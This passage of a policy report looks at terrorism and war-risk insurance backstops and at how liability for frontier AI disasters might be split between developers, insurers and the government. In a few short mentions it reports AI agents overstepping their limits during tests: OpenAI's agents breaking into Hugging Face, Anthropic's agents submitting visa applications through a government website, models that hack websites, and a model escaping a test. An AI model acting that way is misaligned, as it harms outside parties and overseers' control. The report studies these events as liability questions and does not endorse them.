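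The lack of a decision still mattered to local businesses. A shop that had declined terrorism cover, for example, might have a policy that excluded certified acts. Its insurer could then refuse to pay for broken windows if the secretary certified the bombing. If he did not, the shop's ordinary cover applied unless the policy also excluded uncertified terrorism. Certification could therefore harm some victims, and because the secretary had no deadline to decide, neither the shop nor its insurer could be sure who would pay.

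One of several bills before Congress as the 2014 expiry approached would have made the secretary of homeland security the lead authority for certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2014). In 2015 Congress gave that secretary a role in the process but left the decision with the Treasury.

### How share prices reacted to the Act

*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) studied share prices around 13 events that led up to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. It covered the industries the Act was most likely to affect, including banking, construction, insurance, property investment trusts, transport and public utilities. The effect was neutral at best for property and casualty insurers and mainly negative for the other industries. If investors had expected no help after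 an attack, the federal backstop should have raised the share prices of the companies it protected.

The simple explanation for the insurers' result is that the Act took away their freedom to stop selling terrorism cover. For the other industries, Brown and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The Act may have got in the way of better private arrangements, it did not deal with nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, and it may have lowered investors' hopes of federal aid after an attack.

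The last of these would mean that a limited written promise had replaced a more valuable unwritten one. Investors had reason to hope for federal aid, because Congress had approved $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines within two weeks of the 2001 attacks. If another attack would cause property companies $10 billion of uninsured losses, and investors saw a 50 per cent chance that Congress would cover them all, they would expect $5 billion of help. Once companies could buy federally backed insurance, Congress might feel less obliged to rescue those that had not bought it. Investors might then lower the chance to 10 per cent, reducing the expected help to $1 billion. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 5 per cent, the companies would lose expected aid worth $200 million a year, which could outweigh the benefit of easier access to insurance.

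The share prices cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. The lack of cover for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks is the weakest of the three on its own, since companies had no such cover before the Act either. It could have lowered share prices only if investors had been hoping for a broader law. Trout's view that the programme reduced charity hazard fits the explanation about lost hopes of aid. But investors learned about the Act gradually, during a year of falling share prices and talk of war, so unrelated news may explain part of the result.

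### Renewal after 2027

The programme will end on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 for a seven-year extension on 29 June 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both chambers must approve the same text before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, or start again with new bills. Insurers want Congress to finish in 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run beyond the expiry date.

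The bills differ over thresholds. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. According to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, the secretary would also have to announce a certification review within 30 days of starting it, and could announce that an event was not under review. After another attack like the Boston bombing, businesses would at least know whether to expect a decision.

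Congress created the federal terrorism insurance programme as a temporary measure, but few of its members oppose renewing it. The U.S. Treasury Department believes private insurers still could not absorb the risk alone. Webel is more cautious, because the programme has been in place throughout the market's calm period and nobody knows how much cover insurers would offer without it.

There is more disagreement about cyberattacks. TRIA can already apply to them, and the U.S. Treasury Department modelled one in which terrorists release self-spreading ransomware. In the worst year in a thousand, the modelled attack cost 61 insurers $49.2 billion. If criminals had released the same ransomware only for money, the Treasury secretary could not have certified the attack as terrorism, and the government would have paid nothing for identical damage. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that TRIA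 does not suit cyber risk and proposes a separate federal scheme that would pay once total losses passed a set amount.

### War-risk cover in the Strait of Hormuz

Ordinary marine policies exclude war, so shipowners buy separate cover for it. War-risk insurers can usually cancel that cover at a few days' notice. After war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, insurers withdrew cover for the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's traded oil. By 6 March traffic had "all but stopped", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Launches $20 Billion Reinsurance Plan to Ease Gulf Oil Trade* (2026).

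President Trump had ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that finances and insures investment abroad, to offer insurance "at a very reasonable price". On 6 March the DFC announced reinsurance for losses of up to about $20 billion "on a rolling basis". Four days later it had still not named the insurers that could take part, according to Clark Hill's *Trump Administration Provides "Sovereign Backstop" Reinsurance Facility for Persian Gulf Maritime Shipping* (2026). On 11 March the DFC chose the insurer Chubb to lead the plan. Wells (2026) reported in *Chubb to serve as lead underwriter for DFC’s $20bn Maritime Reinsurance plan* that the cover would start with ships and cargo and be available only to vessels that met the government's criteria.

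Those first terms left out the owner's liability to others, such as for an oil spill. A spill can cost more than the tanker is worth, and the rating agency Moody's called the omission a deal-killer for most shipowners moving crude oil through the strait. Chubb added liability cover on 20 March, two weeks after the first announcement, according to Carrier Management (2026). Chubb also said it would set prices and issue the policies itself. But the law firm Anderson Kill, which represents policyholders, complained in *DFC Reinsurance in the Gulf Potentially Significant But Not a Cure all* that nobody had explained which ships qualified or what the policies excluded.

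The word "rolling" was also ambiguous. If it meant that the DFC could reinsure $20 billion of ships and cargo at a time, and a tanker and its oil were worth $300 million, the limit would cover about 67 such voyages at once, or fewer if liability also counted towards it. Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026) reported that six more American insurers joined in early April and, with Chubb, added $20 billion. The resulting $40 billion was the amount on offer and doesn't show how much cover shipowners had bought.

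### Fear of attack and lack of insurance

A ship may stay in port because its owner cannot insure it or because the voyage is too dangerous, and government cover is a good remedy only for the lack of insurance. Suppose a tanker worth $100 million would earn $3 million from a voyage, before the cost of war-risk insurance. If the chance of losing the ship is 1 per cent, a fair premium is $1 million and the voyage is worth making. But the owner's bank may not let the ship sail uninsured. If private insurers have withdrawn, the government can sell cover at the fair price, which lets the tanker sail at no expected cost to taxpayers.

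If the chance of losing the ship is 10 per cent, the fair premium is $10 million, more than the voyage earns. The owner would keep the ship in port even if every insurer offered cover at that price. The government could charge only $1 million, leaving the owner a $2 million profit, but taxpayers would lose an average of $9 million on such a policy. The crew might also refuse to sail, since insurance does not protect them from missiles.

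The events of March 2026 fit both explanations. Traffic did not recover after the DFC's announcement on 6 March, which might suggest that danger was the main obstacle, but the offer lacked the liability cover that tanker owners needed until Chubb added it on 20 March. Carrier Management reported that the strait was still effectively closed on 23 March, but three days was too soon to judge the fuller offer. If ships had returned once they could buy full cover, while attacks continued at the same rate, lack of insurance would have been the more likely obstacle. A return only after a ceasefire or with naval escorts would be harder to interpret, because less danger would also make private insurers willing to sell cover again.

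## Who bears losses from frontier AI today

For now, a large loss from frontier AI would fall mainly on the developer, its business customers and the people harmed. Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI as policies come up for renewal, which is slower than in the Strait of Hormuz, where they withdrew within days. Congress has not created a programme to replace that cover.

### Insurance for developers and their customers

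OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to CSIS. That is 0.6 per cent of the $50 billion accident in the earlier example, and 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle copyright claims, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Copyright claims concern how a developer obtained its training data rather than an accident, but settling them leaves the developer with less money to compensate victims of any later accident.

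Many businesses that use AI still have some cover because insurers wrote their standard policies before generative AI spread and did not exclude it. Insurers are now seeking to exclude it. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval only permits an insurer to exclude AI, so these figures do not measure how many policies already do.

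A few specialist insurers are instead expanding their cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. Beazley asks businesses how they govern their use of AI before covering them. But the largest limits specialists sell are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

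Developers also cap their liability to customers by contract. Suppose an AI system corrupts a hospital's records and causes a $40 million loss, and the contract limits the developer's liability to $1 million. An older insurance policy with a high enough limit would pay the other $39 million. If the hospital's insurer has excluded AI, the hospital bears that $39 million itself, or $14 million if it has bought a specialist policy with a $25 million limit. A hospital that had no contract with the developer could sue for the full $40 million, but it would have to prove that the developer was liable.

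### Losses from a shared fault

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine tests known as the Berliner criteria. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright. Insurers do not know the largest loss it could cause or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether customers have the safety measures they describe.

There are few past losses to fill these gaps. The total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, but the 2021 total must have been small, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Claims are becoming more common, but insurers cannot estimate from this growth how much the worst one might cost.

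The largest possible loss depends on how many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will almost never receive more than 130, so $130 million is enough to pay the claims in nearly every year.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use one model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it harms them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It would need about 77 times as much money in reserve. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer has not covered other insurers against the same fault.

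If the customers were divided equally among five models with unrelated faults, a single fault would cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion. An insurer could therefore reduce its exposure by limiting how many of its customers depended on any one model. It would first have to know which models they used, and customers may not know this themselves when the model is inside software they bought from another company.

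The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey reply that fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated. The history of cyber insurance partly supports their view. Insurers began with narrow exclusions in the late 1990s, and a separate market for cyber policies developed in the 2010s. Insurers seem to be following the same path with AI. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS thinks insurers never developed a reliable way to check customers' precautions. Insurers will probably learn to cover ordinary AI mistakes much sooner than a fault that harms thousands of customers at once.

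### OpenAI's remarks in November 2025

The public argument about a backstop began with investment losses. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure and allow companies to borrow a larger share of the cost. Such a guarantee would have protected the projects' lenders. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

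The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only to support chip factories in America.

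However, OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres. A tax credit is public support but not a backstop, because it lowers the cost of a project whether or not the project later fails.

Altman had separately told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. In his post on 6 November, he said he meant a catastrophe, such as a criminal using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, not a company that had built too many data centres. He did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. His prediction therefore concerned third-party losses, whereas Friar's remark, which became public the same week, concerned investment losses. Altman did not specify whether the government would pay the victims, pay the developer, or pay neither and respond in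 another way, such as with emergency services.

The Nasdaq share index fell about 1.9 per cent on 6 November. A report that day showed the most job cuts for any October in more than 20 years, and investors had been selling expensive technology shares all week. OpenAI had no listed shares. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether investors had hoped for a guarantee.

Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout applies best to a developer that fails alone, because rivals could hire its staff, buy its models and serve its customers. If all five developers ran out of money together, none could take over the others, and the government would face the situation Farhi and Tirole describe, where it helps a whole sector although it would have let a single firm fail.

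Suppose lenders believe Sacks that a developer failing alone would not be rescued, but see a 60 per cent chance of full rescue in a general collapse. A developer has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and a default without rescue would cost lenders 60 per cent of their loan. With no chance of rescue, the fair spread is 240 basis points. The chance of a sector-wide rescue lowers it to 204 basis points if three-quarters of the default risk comes from the developer failing alone, and to 132 if three-quarters comes from a general collapse. Developers depend on many of the same investors and chip suppliers, so the lower figure could be more realistic.

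Members of Congress have also proposed "no bailout" resolutions. A resolution that only expresses the opinion of one or both chambers does not bind the government. A law against rescues would be harder to reverse, but a later Congress could still repeal it during a crisis.

### Refusing to take over liability

In September 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would not shield AI developers from liability for third-party losses (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He accused them of warning about an extinction-level risk while asking the government to take liability "off of our hands". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

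Taken literally, Bessent's refusal rules out a liability cap and probably an indemnity, since he also said that the government could not take responsibility in the companies' place. The government could still pay victims and then claim the money from the developer. It could also lend to a developer that was running out of money, since a loan would not reduce the developer's liability. A lender could therefore believe Bessent and still expect the government to rescue a developer.

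Other officials took the same position the next month. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, cited existing product-liability law as one way to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said of models that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

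Clayton also gave an example of a developer that had to deal with the consequences of its own tests. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and the government told the company to help those affected repair their systems. That problem is much smaller than a debt the company cannot pay. The administration's position could still change, since the task force has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend a policy to the president.

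### Relief after cyberattacks

At a meeting on 12 November 2026, the same task force discussed legal relief after cyberattacks. Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a recommendation meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. An unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension.

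Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes advice to regulators not to penalize companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. In a spokesperson's version, reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, officials discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

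The scope of the relief from penalties would matter to a developer whose model broke into a hospital. If the relief covers only organizations that suffer attacks, the hospital could avoid a penalty for weak security, but the developer would gain nothing. If it also covers AI companies that report their own incidents, regulators might spare the developer a penalty too. A regulator's decision not to impose a penalty would not by itself cancel the hospital's right to sue the developer.

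None of these accounts mentions public money or a promise to pay damages, so the relief does not directly contradict Bessent's refusal. But according to Bloomberg, it softened the administration's approach from a month earlier, when the task force warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. The relief might also improve safety, since companies that expect punishment have a reason to hide what went wrong.

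Congress could go further than regulators. A 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor and share information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC objects to a proposal from some senators to limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them.

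### The president's intervention at Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026, after he admitted having been unfaithful to his wife. American officials suspected that one of the women involved worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied. President Trump lobbied the board to take him back, and Bessent was among the advisers who helped persuade it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Why Trump wanted Jensen Huang back as Nvidia CEO*.

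Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its board said input from senior officials had convinced it that his return posed no risk to national security, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Want to Protect Our Geniuses'*. The reports describe lobbying, public statements and security assurances, but no loan, guarantee or purchase of shares. The president's intervention was therefore not a backstop, although it may have shown investors how much he wanted to protect the company.

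Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent that day, adding roughly $1 trillion to its value, and the S&P 500 rose by about 4.7 per cent, according to Romm, Ember and Smith in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go to keep AI*. If Nvidia made up 6 per cent of the index, it would account for about 1.8 percentage points of the index's rise, and other companies would account for the rest.

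Investors learned on the same day that Huang was back, that the company considered the security question settled and that Trump had personally pressed for his return. Nvidia's shares had fallen after Huang's departure, so much of the rise may have reversed that loss. A shareholder who thought Huang was an exceptional manager would have bought shares even if the government had not been involved.

The episode is mixed evidence for investors in other AI companies. When asked whether the stock market had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so" but said the long term had mattered more. Haberman, Swan and colleagues report in *Trump backed Huang despite spy allegations* that his aides said he saw Nvidia as essentially too big to fail and described his strong personal attachment to Huang. Trump also feared that a Chinese firm might hire Huang. At the end of 2025, the president had Nvidia holdings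 worth between $12.5 million and $58 million. The more these reasons specific to Huang and Nvidia mattered, the less his actions reveal about what he would do for a developer whose chief executive he disliked.

Nvidia also finances other AI companies. If lenders think the government will protect Nvidia, they may feel safer lending to a developer that Nvidia supports, even if they don't expect the government to help the developer directly. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute worries that investors will put money into companies because politicians favour them rather than because they are sound.

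A researcher would need AI companies' credit spreads to measure an implicit guarantee of their debt. The share prices of 23 November do not measure it, because shareholders can lose everything in a rescue that repays lenders in full.

### Public ownership

In August 2025 the government agreed to acquire about a tenth of Intel, a chipmaker that is not a frontier AI developer, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel's shareholders received public capital but no promise that the government would cover later losses.

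Even so, owning shares in a company can make a government's later refusal to rescue it less believable. If a rescue would cost $40 billion and spare the country $30 billion of wider damage, a government with no stake would let the company fail. But if the government owned shares that would be worth $15 billion after a rescue and nothing without one, the rescue would be worth $45 billion to it, and it would pay. A proposal to give the public a share of AI companies' profits could therefore make lenders more confident of a rescue, unless the government could sell its shares before a crisis.

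### Whether developers can count on help

Trout bases his case for charity hazard on two situations in which he thinks governments cannot credibly refuse help. One is the collapse of a critical sector. Large technology firms have spent roughly $800 billion on data centres and their equipment in 2026. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who helped measure the banks' implicit guarantee, estimates that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Romm and colleagues report that nearly all of the 19 officials at the Federal Reserve's October meeting mentioned what might happen if AI investments disappointed investors.

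Given these figures, the government would probably respond to a general collapse, but it could do so without rescuing the developers. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates or lend to sound banks while AI companies went bankrupt. Their data centres and models would still exist, and new owners could run them. The case for a rescue would be stronger if hospitals or power companies depended on a model that nobody could keep running through a bankruptcy. So the industry as a whole probably meets Trout's first condition, but the case that any single developer meets it is much weaker.

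The other situation is a disaster with many victims. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress created a fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. The same law limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage, and people who accepted money from the fund generally gave up their right to sue the airlines. Despite Bessent's refusal, an AI developer might hope for similar treatment if a terrorist misused its model. It would have less reason to do so if its own agents caused the harm during a careless test.

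Help for victims makes a developer less careful only if it reduces what the developer expects to pay. It would not do so if the government took over the victims' claims against the developer in full. The hospitals might still become less careful. For example, a hospital with a 1 per cent chance of a $25 million loss each year might pay $300,000 a year for insurance. If it thought the government would cover half of such losses on average, it would expect the policy to save it only $125,000 a year and might not buy it. This effect is limited while insurers offer hospitals so little AI cover.

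Trout adds that a regulatory backlash and a rescue partly rule each other out. A government that closes a developer after an accident will not also preserve its owners' profits. Suppose those future profits are worth $100 billion, and a $1 billion precaution lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points. Leaving aside damages, if the owners expect closure after 70 per cent of accidents and a generous rescue after the rest, the precaution saves them $2.1 billion on average, which is more than it costs. If they expect closure after only 20 per cent, it saves them $0.6 billion, so they skip it.

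The two can also happen together, as when the state both financed and took over TEPCO. American AI policy was also mixed in the autumn of 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission prepared for legal action against AI companies over product safety while the task force was proposing relief for cyber incidents. Trout's argument holds better for the developer that caused an accident than for its rivals, which might receive emergency loans because the public had lost trust in all developers.

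The Nvidia episode is weak evidence about whether a president would rescue an AI developer after an accident, because the company's trouble came from its chief executive's private life. Trump could support Huang without asking victims of an AI system to accept it. Some Republicans still objected on national security grounds, House committees scheduled a closed-door interview with Huang for 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a public hearing for 3 December. A president who wanted to rescue a developer whose model had disabled hospitals would face much stronger opposition and would probably need Congress to approve the money.

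## How an AI backstop could divide, price and condition its cover

Lawyers, insurers and think tanks have proposed ways to decide in advance who would pay for an AI disaster. Most of the proposals would make private firms bear the first losses and the government only the largest. They differ on how much of the losses in between the AI industry should pay.

### The main proposals

Trout's 2024 scheme has the fewest parties, because the government would deal directly with developers. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, would have to join an "AI Disaster Insurance Program". The government would charge a fee for each training run based on its risk, and would indemnify the developer in return.

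*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover rare extreme losses. Its precedents include crop and flood insurance as well as the nuclear and terrorism schemes.

In July 2026 a group that included insurers, brokers and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI published a longer plan, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though not every author endorsed all of it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think private markets could just about absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but expect governments to provide most of the money for losses above roughly $50 billion. They also suggest a mutual, an insurer that the AI developers would own together, to bear losses too large for ordinary insurers. *The Insurability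 Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 26 insurance products with 55 threats and likewise concludes that a failure at a major model provider needs more than conventional liability cover.

CSIS would introduce its backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses cannot insure. Congress could then judge how large a backstop should be, or whether the country needs one. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers fill the gap themselves, because it would never pay out. The Treasury would pay nothing in that case, but the promise of a backstop can still make developers less careful.

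In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes holding AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages, partly so that they monitor one another. If one developer could not pay for its accident, the others would have to pay the rest. This could reduce the loss that a government backstop has to cover, though it is not itself a backstop because the government pays nothing.

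### A $60 billion loss in three layers

Suppose one developer's model causes an accident with $60 billion of damages. The developer's insurer pays the first $0.5 billion and an industry pool pays the next $20 billion, so the government's layer attaches at $20.5 billion. The government pays

*G* = max(60 − 20.5, 0) = 39.5

billion dollars, if the programme's limit is at least that high.

The $500 million and $20 billion figures have some basis in the proposals. CSIS credits *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with a sketch of about $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But that paper gives $500 million as the size of the first layer in the American nuclear scheme, and it labels the proportions of its own AI diagram as illustrative. The $20 billion is an assumption within CSIS's range. The $60 billion total is also an assumption, and the government's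 $39.5 billion is the remainder.

If five developers shared the pool's cost equally, each would owe $4 billion. The developer that caused the accident would bear 20 cents of each extra dollar of damage in this layer, compared with about one cent for the owner of a single American reactor. The larger share gives developers a stronger reason to take care, but a pool with so few members depends heavily on each one staying solvent. If the responsible developer went bankrupt before paying, either the other four would have to pay $5 billion each or victims or taxpayers would bear the missing $4 billion.

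The same accident would cost the government very different amounts under the other proposals. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer has $0.5 billion of insurance where a scheme requires it and that, under shared liability, the developer can raise $20 billion in total before its rivals have to contribute.

| Arrangement (billions of dollars) | Developer or its insurer | Industry | Government |
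|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, as above | 0.5 | 20 | 39.5 |
| Stetler, if the pool pays nothing towards a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Trout's indemnity, if it covers the whole loss | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Friedman's shared liability | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Stetler's scheme has the same three parties as the layered example, yet it could cost the government $20 billion more, because his pool is for frequent, smaller losses. Under shared liability, each of the four rivals would owe $10 billion. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would save each of them $0.3 billion a year on average, so they would have a reason to press for it. But they might not learn enough about a competitor's secret work to know what to ask for, and they could use safety complaints to hold the competitor back. A start-up might be unable to pay its $10 billion share.

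### Pricing without a record of losses

To price a layer, an insurer multiplies each possible payment by its probability and adds the results. Suppose there are only three possible accidents, with these assumed chances:

| Damages | Chance per year | Insurer pays | Pool pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| $20 billion | 0.3% | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion | 0 |
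| $60 billion | 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Expected cost per year | | $7 million | $123.5 million | $39.5 million |

If the chance of the largest accident were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the government's expected cost would rise tenfold to $395 million, while the insurer's would rise only to $11.5 million. The government's price therefore depends on the probability that is hardest to estimate.

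No AI accident has caused damage on this scale, and a few years without one are weak evidence about the odds. If a $60 billion accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of going five years without one. The technology also changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. CSIS's incident database would help insurers estimate the chance of common mistakes, but it might be of little use for estimating the chance of the accident in the table's last row.

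Insurers have managed without such records before. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives satellites and the first nuclear plants as examples. Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expects insurers to look at a model's training compute, its test results and how widely people use it. He expects them to charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would give the developer a reason to be open.

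That caution could make cover expensive. After talking to insurers, Trout expects premiums of about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and little cover much above $500 million. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. At the rates Trout expects, the $0.5 billion policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with an expected cost of $7 million in the table.

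If the government charged the lowest of these AI rates for its own layer, developers would pay about $2.4 billion a year, 60 times the expected cost. A government could reasonably charge less than an insurer, because it can borrow after an accident and doesn't need to keep capital in reserve. But critics could call the difference a subsidy. Insurance Journal's *Senator Schiff Brings Back Idea of Federal Reinsurance Program* (2025) reports a similar complaint from the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which said a proposal for federal reinsurance of natural catastrophes would shift risk to taxpayers without solving the insurance market's main problems.

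Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and prefer the nuclear model, under which the government has collected slightly more than it has paid. A layer of industry money would also reduce the subsidy in the AI example, by taking $20 billion off the government's bill. The government would still have to decide what to charge for covering the remaining $39.5 billion. If the table's probabilities are right, any fee below $39.5 million a year is a subsidy. But nobody can check those probabilities, so the government could not prove that a higher fee was enough.

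### Asking experts for the odds

Trout would get the probabilities by surveying experts, perhaps once a year. They might be asked how likely a model trained with a certain amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. A government agency would separately estimate the harm from each disaster. If the experts' median estimate were 0.1 per cent and the agency expected the government to pay $39.5 billion if the disaster happened, the fee would be $39.5 million.

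Experts might answer carelessly, and some would have reason to lie. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays experts whose answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In its usual form, the score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share / predicted share),

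where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (strictly, a geometric average). A separate part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose experts are asked whether a risk is below 0.1 per cent, between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or above 1 per cent. If 30 per cent choose the highest range but the group predicted that only 15 per cent would, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If 20 per cent choose the lowest range but the group predicted that 25 per cent would, that answer scores about −0.22.

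The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own experience as evidence of what others have seen. An expert who has watched a model escape from a test will expect more colleagues to be worried than someone who hasn't. She will therefore expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. This works only if she believes that enough others are also answering honestly.

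Developers would take part in the survey, and they would have a reason to understate the risk because a low estimate would reduce their fees. If a false answer saved a developer $20 million, a $1 million reward for honesty would be too small to deter it. Trout would either make the rewards much larger or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk. Trout sees this as a safeguard against developers agreeing to report low risks, since each could gain by breaking the agreement, but it could also push the estimates too high.

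A small group of experts would make the scores unreliable. With only ten respondents, one changed answer could reduce the share choosing the highest range from 30 to 20 per cent and its score from 0.69 to 0.29. Trout wants the great majority of respondents to be independent of the developers, but many of the people who know most about the newest models work for those companies.

Shared bias is harder to correct, because the serum compares experts' answers only with one another, not with the true rate of accidents. If most experts have learned the same mistaken theory, they can all report it honestly and still be paid. Better rewards would not correct the mistake, and it could take decades of accidents to reveal it.

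Experts could also collude. Suppose 20 out of 100 respondents agree to choose the lowest range, and 16 of the other 80 choose it honestly. That range's share is then 36 per cent. If the predicted share is still 25 per cent, the score for choosing it rises from −0.22 to 0.36, so the colluders earn money for lowering the estimate. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. He would also stop participants from privately surveying experts shortly beforehand, because the method needs people to predict others' answers from their own knowledge.

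Trout cites one study of the serum, from a marketing journal, and says it needs more testing. The survey might still be better than one official's guess, but it gives the government a weak basis for setting a developer's fee at $40 million rather than $400 million.

### Fees before an accident and assessments after it

At $39.5 million a year, the government would need 1,000 years to collect the $39.5 billion it might owe, ignoring interest. An advance fee would therefore not pay for an early accident. Its main use is to charge developers, when they are deciding what to train, for the risk they create.

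An assessment after the event requires no estimate of probabilities, because the cost of the accident is already known. Each of the five pool members would pay nothing before the accident and $4 billion after it. But a developer might have left the industry by then, and the others would have to raise the money when investors were most afraid of AI companies. Under equal assessments, careful and careless developers would also pay the same amount.

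If the pool instead charged its expected cost in advance, each member would pay about $25 million a year. Even a start-up could probably afford that, and the pool could charge careless members more. But if the accident happened in the first year, the pool would have only $123.5 million and need to borrow nearly $20 billion, most likely from the government.

Trout criticizes the American oil spill fund because it gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which an oil company pays whether its ships are safe or not.

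A fee for each training run has a similar weakness, because it stays the same if the risk changes after the run. A developer could pay the fee for a model it meant to keep on its own servers and later publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. Weil proposes one-year insurance policies that would cover everything a developer does. The insurer would reassess the developer if it published a model's weights, started a new frontier training run or discovered unexpected abilities in a model.

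Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which in its standard form makes a project's total funding

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would add $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula thus favours research that several developers find useful, though they could exploit it by funding one another's projects. Money spent this way could prevent accidents, but it would not be available to pay victims.

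### Catastrophe bonds

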